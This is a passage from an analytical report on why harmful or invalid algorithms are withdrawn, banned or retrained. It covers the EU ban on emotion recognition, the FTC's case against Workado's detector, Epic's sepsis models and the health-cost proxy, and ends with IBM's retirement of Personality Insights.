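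Early public notice, access for auditors and publicity all helped critics. Oregon's human-services department had been piloting a child-welfare screening tool for four years when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator asked the department about racial bias, and two weeks after the story it decided to stop using the tool. Law was the last of the seven factors Johnson and colleagues identified. New legislation against a specific kind of algorithm worked faster than lawsuits under older laws, but it usually bound only the organisation that used the algorithm, so the vendor could still sell it elsewhere.

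The seven factors do not include the strength of the scientific case against an algorithm, although access for auditors comes close. That may be because the researchers looked for campaigns against harmful algorithms and selected cases partly for having enough public documents to reconstruct events. They are therefore likely to have missed systems that an owner dropped quietly after a disappointing internal test, where evidence might have mattered most. For the same reason, 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. The count is also generous, since it includes any product that at least one customer gave up. The policing product PredPol, for example, counts as abandoned although many police departments had bought it.

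### Harm, ineffectiveness and invalidity

Johnson and colleagues sorted the harms in their cases into five types, only one of which concerns whether a system works. That type, "quality of service", covers both dysfunctional systems and those that work worse for some groups. It would include an algorithm that measures nothing as well as one that makes too many mistakes.

In three of the 40 cases, the descriptions point to a problem with what the algorithm measured. Houston's schools judged teachers by a statistical model of their pupils' test scores. American health systems used the cost of patients' care to decide who would benefit most from extra help, and researchers showed that this disadvantaged Black patients. In Chile, an outside audit concluded that a system for finding children at risk relied on variables that measured poverty rather than safety. The description of a fourth case,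 Epic's sepsis model, is about inaccuracy.

None of these is a clear example of an owner abandoning an algorithm because the owner accepted that it was invalid. Houston stopped using the model to evaluate teachers as part of a legal settlement, which ended the dispute without deciding whether the model was valid. Chile's government rejected the audit. The researchers who studied the health algorithm presented their finding as one about racial bias, although the bias came from a poor proxy.

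*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a survey of government systems, separates the reasons somewhat better. It identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. It recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so the counts for different factors overlap.

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
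|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil-society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |
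| Other | 5 |

Doubts about effectiveness influenced more than twice as many decisions as official concern about privacy or bias, which suggests that organisations don't respond only to scandal. But the table combines reasons for a decision with pressures that led to it, and these can overlap. A newspaper investigation, for example, may put pressure on an organisation by reporting that its system doesn't work. The 61 also include 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition, where there may have been nothing to withdraw.

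Redden and colleagues define effectiveness as whether a system does what its designers intended. This definition separates ineffectiveness from intrusion and bias, but it covers both invalidity and inaccuracy, so the count doesn't show how many of the 31 systems a better model could have fixed.

Agencies also differ in who has to produce the evidence. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive-policing system it was testing, and drew on the review in deciding not to adopt the system. In Australia, people accused of owing money to the state under the "robodebt" system had to prove that they owed nothing. Thousands were wrongly accused, and the system ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and lawsuits.

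### Stated reasons and likely motives

Few of the owners in the 40 cases explained themselves publicly, and those that did usually cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had other motives, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial prospects.

In July 2026 the surveillance company Flock Safety announced that it had removed a feature called Distress Detection. Flock sells microphones that detect gunshots in cities, and the feature, which it had been piloting, used them to listen for people in trouble. The company said it made the decision "after careful consideration and community consultation", an explanation that fits almost any motive. *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio “Distress Detection” Of Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2026) describes the campaign against the feature by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, which began in October 2025.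 The EFF argued that the feature threatened civil liberties, might send armed police to any loud encounter in the street, and would break eavesdropping laws in several places.

Guariglia is sceptical about whether the feature worked, writing that it "purported" to find distress, but the only feature he explicitly calls inaccurate is gunshot detection, which Flock has kept. The strongest scientific objection to Distress Detection comes from a change in its advertising. Flock first said that the microphones would listen for "screaming", then changed the word to "distress" after EFF's initial criticism. The new wording sounded less like eavesdropping, but it made the claim harder to prove. Anyone can check whether a recording contains a scream, but a listener has to infer distress, since people also scream at football matches and on birthdays.

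In its announcement, Flock cited "consultation" but didn't say what the people consulted objected to. They may have disliked being overheard, feared false alarms or doubted that the software could recognise distress. Flock may also have worried about lawsuits or found that few police departments wanted the feature. The announcement therefore provides no evidence about whether the feature was valid.

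Companies have good reasons to be vague about why they withdrew a feature. Admitting that it never measured what its name implied would raise questions about past advertising and about the people it had assessed. A company can avoid those questions by citing consultation instead. A scientific explanation can also be convenient, because it sounds more principled than saying that a product was unpopular or unprofitable. Outsiders therefore have to compare a company's explanation with its actions.

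If a company's stated reason is its real one, the company should also withdraw other features to which that reason applies. HireVue kept scoring applicants' tone of voice for a while after it had called non-verbal data nearly useless. Flock's explanation is too general to test in this way. The timing of a withdrawal can also help show whether the stated reason is the real one. If the evidence had already been public for months, something else probably prompted the decision.

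Oregon acted two weeks after the Associated Press story, so the story almost certainly prompted the decision, but the officials' motive is unclear. The story also reported that such tools could harden racial disparities. Officials may have found this convincing, or they may only have wanted the coverage to stop.

### The European ban on emotion recognition

Legislators can make a company's motives irrelevant by banning a practice. Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers companies that place such systems on the market as well as those that use them, whereas the policies that Johnson and colleagues found in their cases restricted only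 the use of algorithms.

One reason the Act gives for the ban is scientific invalidity. Recital 44, part of its introductory text, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, and lists their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These failings correspond to three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set in a 2019 review. The recital omits the fourth, independent evidence of what the people studied were feeling. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite the review in a footnote.

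The ban rests on more than weak science. The recital also mentions discrimination and intrusion, and the Commission stresses that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. A scowl is no better as evidence of anger in a shop than in an office, so it is this imbalance of power that determines where the ban applies. Outside workplaces and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk and permits it subject to conditions. For example, a call centre may not use software to judge from an agent's voice whether the agent is angry, but the ban does not stop it from using the software on the customer.

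The guidelines separate observation from inference much as the science does. Under them, software is recognising emotion if it concludes that a newsreader is happy, but not if it only counts how often the newsreader smiles. A company can't avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so a system may warn a driver who seems tired. By the same reasoning, Flock's original claim to detect screaming would describe an observation, while its later claim to detect distress might describe an emotion.

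The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and gestures. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines exclude inferences from written text and apply the ban to recruitment and school admissions. They leave some questions open, such as whether the ban covers software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The article mentions only emotions, but the Commission reads the ban as extending to intentions, such as whether a student is about to become violent. Neither the article nor the Commission's interpretation includes personality traits, so software that rates a job applicant's conscientiousness from a video falls outside this ban, although its scientific basis may be just as weak.

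The medical and safety exceptions raise the same problem as Microsoft's exception for blind users, because inferring emotion from a face is no more reliable in a clinic than in an office. The guidelines partly deal with this by keeping the exceptions narrow. Therapeutic systems must be CE-marked medical devices, which means they must also meet EU medical-device law. Monitoring employees for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud, and an employer may rely on it only where strictly necessary. A system that can't detect the danger would be hard to defend as necessary, so the employer should still need evidence that the system works.

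Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, a compliance firm's guide. The Future of Privacy Forum gives an example of enforcement from before the ban. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority penalised Budapest Bank under the EU's general data-protection law for using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers in voice recordings, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The Forum says the authority's reasoning concerned the risk to people's rights and the subordinate position of employees, and did not depend on whether the software could recognise emotions.

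### Evidence for accuracy claims

Under the law that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, a company that advertises how well a product works must have evidence when it makes the claim. In 2025 the agency applied this to Workado, an Arizona company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3 per cent accurate.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the accuracy figure was genuine, but it was for academic text. Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the model behind the detector. They had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and had published it with their test results. Workado applied the figure to a product that it sold mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also claimed that the detector worked on text from other models, such as Claude and GPT-4. The students' results for non-academic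 text were much worse. The best accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and the model caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

The FTC's press release called 53 per cent the accuracy rate and quoted an official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true of AI-written text, which was what many of Workado's customers submitted, since they wanted to know whether their copy would pass as human. It is unfair to the detector as a whole. Suppose that both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written passages. Accuracy is then the average of the success rates on the two kinds:

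74.5 = (53.2 + *h*) / 2

This makes *h*, the success rate on human writing, 95.8 per cent. The detector would wrongly flag about 4 per cent of human passages, compared with half for a coin flip. Of all its flags, 93 per cent would be correct.

On these figures, Workado's detector did better on both AI-written and human texts than the classifier OpenAI withdrew, although the two were tested on different texts. OpenAI had published its poor results at launch, whereas Workado had advertised a good result that didn't apply. The FTC's case was about the gap between Workado's claim and its evidence, which can be wide or narrow regardless of how good the product is.

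Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars it from claiming or implying anything about how well any of its AI detectors works unless it has reliable evidence. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession. Workado must also keep its test data and any documents explaining why those data suit the product's expected uses. This last requirement is close to Messick's view of validity, and Workado had failed to ask whether its data suited those uses. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, and the order lasts 20 years.

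The order doesn't require Workado to improve the detector or stop selling it. Workado explained the settlement in the email it had to send its subscribers, and said it hoped they would keep using the tool as a guide to better writing. EPIC, which had earlier complained about HireVue, and another advocacy group asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, and it also rejected a request to make Workado tell customers they could cancel. The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to publish a statement of the supporting evidence on Workado's website, but the final order doesn't include it.

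Requiring companies to have evidence for their claims works well against an inaccurate product like Workado's, but it would be less reliable against an invalid one. A company that sells emotion recognition might claim 95 per cent accuracy and support the claim with a careful test on pictures labelled by human viewers. A regulator would then have to decide whether agreement with viewers is evidence about feelings, which psychologists disagree about. The company could also claim only that its software matches human judgements of expressions, and prove it, but customers might still read the output as emotion.

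### Ban, evidence requirement or voluntary withdrawal

The three approaches stop different things, and respond differently if the science improves.

| | EU ban on emotion inference | FTC order against Workado | Microsoft's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ends | Sale and use at work and in education | Accuracy claims without evidence | Emotion scores in Azure Face |
| Whom it binds | Every company and employer under EU law | One company, for 20 years | One company, for as long as it chooses |
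| What can continue | Use on customers; medical and safety uses | Sale of the detector | Microsoft's accessibility products; other companies' services |
| Effect of better evidence | None, unless legislators amend the Act | The company may make the claim | The company may restore the feature |

Of the three, only a ban protects people from a company that doesn't care about its reputation, but a ban is also the slowest to respond to new evidence. The EU relied on an argument from power and privacy as well as on science, and that argument would still support the ban if someone built a reliable emotion detector. If the EU had relied on science alone, the slowness would be a serious fault, because a reliable detector would remain illegal for a reason that no longer applied.

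An evidence requirement lets a company make a stronger claim as soon as it can support it, without a change to the rule. It also covers many products without having to list them. But it protects buyers more directly than the people the product is used on, because the claims are made to buyers. An employer who knows that a detector is unreliable can still use it on applicants.

Companies that withdraw a capability voluntarily can go further than the law requires. Microsoft stopped selling emotion scores to shops as well as employers, in every country, more than a year before the European ban applied. No court first had to decide what an emotion is. But competitors remain free to take over the customers, and the company does not have to explain its decision, as Flock's case showed.

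Article 5(1)(f) therefore still allows a shop in Paris to score its customers' happiness, as long as it does not score its staff. If France had a rule like the FTC's, the software's seller would need evidence for its accuracy claims, and might comply by claiming only to detect smiles. Because of Microsoft's decision, the shop has to buy the scores from another company.

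## Changing what a model predicts instead of withdrawing it

A product that predicts the wrong thing can sometimes stay in service if its developers change what it predicts. Developers trained two medical algorithms widely used in the United States to predict things that are easy to find in hospital and insurance records. One predicted a doctor's response to sepsis and the other predicted the cost of a patient's care, but the hospitals wanted to know who was developing sepsis and who was ill.

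### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis early. Epic's records software serves 54 per cent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen.

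*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent. Researchers usually summarise such a test with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63.

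The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis, and doctors had already given most of those patients antibiotics on time. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis whose antibiotics came late. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient, which is a fair measure of what the model added to their own judgement.

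Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the study had not accounted for the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. The company also had some support from a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, whose results favoured early-warning alerts (Healthcare IT News, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with a combined 922,754 cases and found a result similar to Michigan's, 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

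### Predicting the doctor

Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the Michigan study, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified its training cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not think the company had miscalculated.

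Under that definition, a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as not having sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply reflect an order a worried doctor had just entered. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital by recalculating the model's performance using only the scores from before certain points in each stay.

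| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of the stays, so an alert that came before the doctors had acted was about as likely to be right as an alert on a randomly chosen patient. Part of the decline may have come from the shortage of data early in a stay, when staff have ordered less. Even so, the alerts would be no more useful, because doctors need the warning early in the stay.

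A model that matched Epic's labels perfectly would have issued its warning at the moment the doctor acted, so matching them more accurately would not have removed the objection. But sepsis is a real condition that shows in a patient's vital signs and blood tests, so Epic could change what the model predicted and keep the product.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new model predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, though it was published two years before that model's release.

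STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes two more changes, based on company documents STAT obtained. Epic had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and now advised each hospital to train the model on its own patients before using it. There was a good case for local training, because the first version did better in some hospitals than in others. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters that looked for the reasons.

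The new target still depends partly on doctors' decisions. To apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records, researchers treat an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody suspected still goes uncounted in both training and testing.

The new version nevertheless performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on the same patients in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. On scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the new version's alerts were correct, compared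 with 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's.

That test used Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had trained the new version to predict, which gave that version an advantage. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model against three definitions, using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, but the AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.94, so the model is evidently detecting more than the peculiarities of one definition. Some leakage may remain, though. Excluding scores from after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

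False alarms remain a problem. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21 per cent of encounters at Mass General Brigham and caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, but only 11 per cent of its alerts were right. The first version's alerts in Michigan were right about as often. The new version did no better on this measure because sepsis was rarer in Boston, occurring in 2.9 per cent of encounters compared with 7 per cent of the Michigan stays. If the new version kept the same detection and false-alarm rates where 7 per cent of patients had sepsis, about 24 per cent of its alerts would be right, about twice the first version's share. That estimate is probably too high, because two-thirds of the Boston patients went home from the emergency department, and they are easier to tell apart from septic patients than people ill enough to be admitted.

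These figures also use a single score for each stay, usually the highest, whereas staff receive alerts throughout the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results calculated both ways at Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area system. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later true one. Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model on its own patients as Tufts had not, got 0.84 over the same eight-hour window. The two studies used different methods, however, so local training may not account for all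 of the difference.

None of the three evaluations measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying of sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. They caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

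### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The second algorithm helped health systems choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had information that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, what its makers had trained it to predict, the scores it gave, and how ill the patients turned out to be. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients in the top 3 per cent of scores forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

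The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, without race, to predict the next year's medical costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, which matters because a person who sees doctors less often also receives fewer diagnoses.

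The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including distance from care, jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Because of this difference in spending, an accurate forecast of cost had to understate Black patients' needs, and improving its accuracy would not have reduced the understatement.

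The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm could not fully match this increase, because the simulation used illnesses that nobody could have known about in advance.

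In a more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
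|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. This was an improvement if the programme was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, because cost was a poor measure of need. A health system that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would have had no reason to change.

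The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the manufacturer was still planning to include the new target in a future release.

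Relying on doctors to correct the scores, without changing what the model predicts, would have achieved little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

### When a new target can help

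Both repairs were possible because the construct was real in each case, a better measure of it already existed, and someone could check the new predictions against what happened next. Sepsis damages organs whether or not a doctor notices. Hospital records contained the test results that Sepsis-3 requires and a list of each patient's illnesses. Whether a patient had become ill was known within hours in one case and within a year in the other.

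These conditions can be met even when people disagree on a definition. Doctors still disagree about how to define sepsis, but Dutta and colleagues could test the model against three definitions because each refers to things hospitals record. The developer of COMPAS, which scores defendants, has a harder problem because no label is obviously better than arrests.

Emotion recognition meets the first condition, since people do get angry. The second is doubtful, because people's reports of their own feelings would be better labels than viewers' judgements but are still unreliable. The repair fails on the third condition. A patient with untreated sepsis gets worse, and the records show it, but nothing that happens later reliably shows whether an employee was angry at a given time.

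The input has to contain information about the new target, even if the labels are perfect. Insurance claims list diagnoses as well as costs, so the health-cost algorithm could learn to predict illness from data it already had. A picture of an angry person who isn't scowling lacks comparable information about the person's anger, so training on honest self-reports would mostly give the developer a more accurate measure of how poorly the product works.

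A company could instead predict something it can check, such as whether a caller will cancel a subscription within a month, but it would then have withdrawn emotion recognition and replaced it with a different product.

### Selling while the evidence is pending

Johnson and colleagues observe that repair has become the dominant response to harmful algorithms, and that repair keeps those algorithms in use. Critics can reasonably object that a developer who promises a better version may keep selling the bad one for years.

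Epic released its new model in August 2022, 14 months after the Michigan study appeared, but the first outside evaluation of it at several health systems came only in February 2026. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new model for live predictions, while more than 100 were still using the original. Some hospitals had switched off the old alerts themselves, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Under a rule like Microsoft's, which requires a team to close such a gap or discontinue the system, a company might argue that releasing a replacement had closed the gap, even though about half its customers still used the old version.

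The usual argument against withdrawal is that hospitals would still have to look for sepsis and decide who gets extra care. This justifies keeping a faulty product only if it works better than whatever would replace it. At Michigan, the first sepsis model did no better than chance before doctors had acted, so switching it off would have done patients little harm. The case for withdrawing the health-cost algorithm is less clear, because it did find people who were sicker than average, and nobody has shown that doctors working without it would have chosen more fairly.

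Hospitals can avoid much of this dilemma by testing a repaired model silently. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, the new version calculated scores for months without showing them to anyone treating patients, so the hospitals could gather evidence without affecting care. This is the cleanest test, and Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run it on both versions at their four health systems. They could not, because the hospitals relied on the alerts and had done so since before anyone outside Epic had properly tested the first version.

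Regulators could instead require evidence before a tool is sold. STAT reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a rival sepsis tool from Bayesian Health. But clearance does not necessarily prove benefit. MedCity News notes that makers of most decision-support software need only show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Repair is therefore a fair alternative to withdrawal if the developer tells customers what is wrong, sets a date for retiring the old version, and keeps the new one from being used in decisions until it has passed a test on new patients. For a sepsis model, the developer can specify that test in advance, including how many hours' warning the model must give and what share of its alarms may be false. A company that promised to repair its emotion recognition could not specify what result would show that the repair had worked,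 so it could keep making the promise indefinitely.

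## What happens to users and to people already judged

When a developer withdraws a capability, users who relied on it for their work or products lose it. The people it assessed may gain nothing, because its conclusions can stay on file and keep affecting them. Developers tend to plan a withdrawal around their users, who pay them and can complain, and leave responsibility for the people assessed to whoever made decisions about them.

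### IBM's Personality Insights

IBM's Watson Personality Insights estimated people's personalities from their writing. A customer's software sent it e-mails, tweets or forum posts and received scores for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), along with the writer's needs, values and likely consumer preferences. IBM stopped letting customers create new instances (their own copies of the service) on 1 December 2020. According to IBM's *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, a reference page for programmers, the company would delete every remaining instance a year later.

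In *Watson PI Deprecated*, Jones (2020) asked on IBM's customer forum for more information. An IBM employee replied that Personality Insights had been "a frozen service for several years" and that the company was closing it for that reason. IBM did not give invalidity as a reason in the reply or on the reference page, which still directed readers to an account of the science behind the service. IBM also did not say why it had frozen the service, which could have been because of poor sales, its engineers' move to newer technology or a loss of confidence in the results.

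The transition confused some customers. Another version of IBM's *Class PersonalityInsightsV3* said they would "still be able to use" the service for a year. But on 4 December 2020 a customer wrote in another forum thread, *Use personality insights* (2020), that the service no longer seemed to be available. A second team reported the same problem, and a third could not upgrade its plan. The extra year probably applied only to existing instances, so customers who needed a new one lost access immediately.

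IBM e-mailed all paying users on 1 November 2020 and offered no migration service, according to a Japanese developer's post, *性格分析APIの「Personality Insights」が提供終了になるので代替APIを探してみた* (2021). The e-mail did not reach everyone. In April 2021, the head of a company in Bogotá replied to Jones that he had learned of the closure from a friend and that nobody at IBM knew about it. By then his company had switched to other products, which he said worked better.

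IBM suggested that customers consider Natural Language Understanding, a service that extracts keywords, sentiment and emotion from text but does not score personality. Four years after the announcement, Hawkins (2024) asked in *Is it possible to map IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding* how to convert its output into the old scores. Six weeks later, an IBM employee offered to look for an expert. Among competitors, Symanto advertised many of Personality Insights' features in *An Alternative to IBM Watson AI Personality Insights*, and Humantic AI, which the customer in Bogotá had recommended, claimed higher accuracy than IBM.

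Any replacement that reproduces the old scores also reproduces their flaws. A developer that withdraws a capability as invalid should therefore help customers with the task they used it for, such as deciding whom to interview, rather than help them find the same score elsewhere.

Some users supply the capability to others and have to tell their customers about the withdrawal. The software company BMC had built IBM's Tone Analyzer, which detected users' sentiment, into its virtual assistant. In *Deprecated and discontinued features*, BMC told its customers that IBM would retire the service by February 2023. BMC stopped activating it for new customers in April 2022, when existing customers had about ten months left before the retirement.

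### What tests of the service found

In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested Personality Insights on a use that IBM had not validated. They paid people to talk on video for a few minutes about something personal, transcribed the recordings and obtained scores for 166 of them. They compared the scores with the speakers' answers to a personality questionnaire and with the average ratings of three doctoral students who had watched the videos.

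| Trait | Correlation with self-reports | Correlation with observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | −0.41 |

The correlations with self-reports average 0.05. Hickman and colleagues give a summary figure of 0.13, which matches the average only if one ignores the minus sign on the neuroticism correlation and so counts it as agreement.

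People whom the service scored as more neurotic tended to describe themselves as less neurotic. The service's neuroticism and conscientiousness scores had a correlation of 0.70, whereas the two traits correlated at −0.51 in the self-reports. The neuroticism scale looks reversed, which a developer could fix by flipping it, but Hickman and colleagues repeatedly checked IBM's documentation and concluded that they had read the score as IBM defined it. IBM told them that an update would correct the problem, but refused to share the correlations between traits from its own validation studies. If the service was already frozen, as the employee's reply in 2020 implies, the update may never have come.

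IBM's own figures were better but not impressive. It had trained the service on the tweets of people who also answered a questionnaire, and reported an average correlation of 0.33 with their answers and an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Don’t you tweet me badly*, a study that used the service, called this an error rate of about 12 per cent. But a program can achieve a small average error without knowing anything about the people it scores. If questionnaire scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, a program that gives everyone the average score will also be wrong by 0.12 on average. A correlation of 0.33 shrinks the error of that guess only to

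√(1 − 0.33²) = 0.94

of its original size, an improvement of about 6 per cent.

The interview test had limits too. The speakers were not applying for jobs, and the short videos supplied less text than the service needed for its best accuracy. The videos may have revealed little about personality to anyone. For openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, individual human observers also agreed poorly with self-reports, and the service did at least as well as they did.

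Later evidence is more favourable. Matthews and Hine (2024), in *Can online content indicate an individual's ‘real-life’ personality?*, ran volunteers' posts from LinkedIn, Twitter, Stack Overflow and Reddit through the service. Among the 101 people with at least 1,000 words of posts, its scores for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated 0.50 to 0.58 with questionnaire scores. The sample was small, and they do not report correlations for the other three traits. Their result is compatible with the interview test because their texts were longer and more like the tweets on which IBM had trained the service. Personality Insights seems to have been unfit for scoring short interviews, but it may have detected real personality differences in longer online writing.

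Nobody can settle the question now, because IBM deleted the service. The deletion also limits researchers who had used it. *Don't you tweet me badly* and its successor, *Tweet you right back*, examined how anxiety spread between leaders and followers on Twitter during the pandemic, and used Personality Insights to control for personality. *Natural Language Processing Tools for Assessing Progress and Outcome* used it to assess veterans in an online programme. Other researchers can reanalyse the stored scores, but they can't produce new ones to check whether the results depended on a flaw in the service. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping an archived version for research only. Cronbach and Meehl thought unproven tests should be limited to research.

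### How much notice to give

A long transition gives customers time to rewrite their software, but it keeps an unsound inference in use. An employer that scores 200 applicants a week would score another 10,400 during a one-year transition. Immediate removal protects those applicants but may break the employer's recruitment system in the middle of a hiring round.

Developers have resolved this dilemma in very different ways.

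| Capability | Notice to existing users | Use after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text classifier | None reported | None |
| HireVue's facial analysis | Public announcement ten months after the decision | Up to about a year, until each model's annual review |
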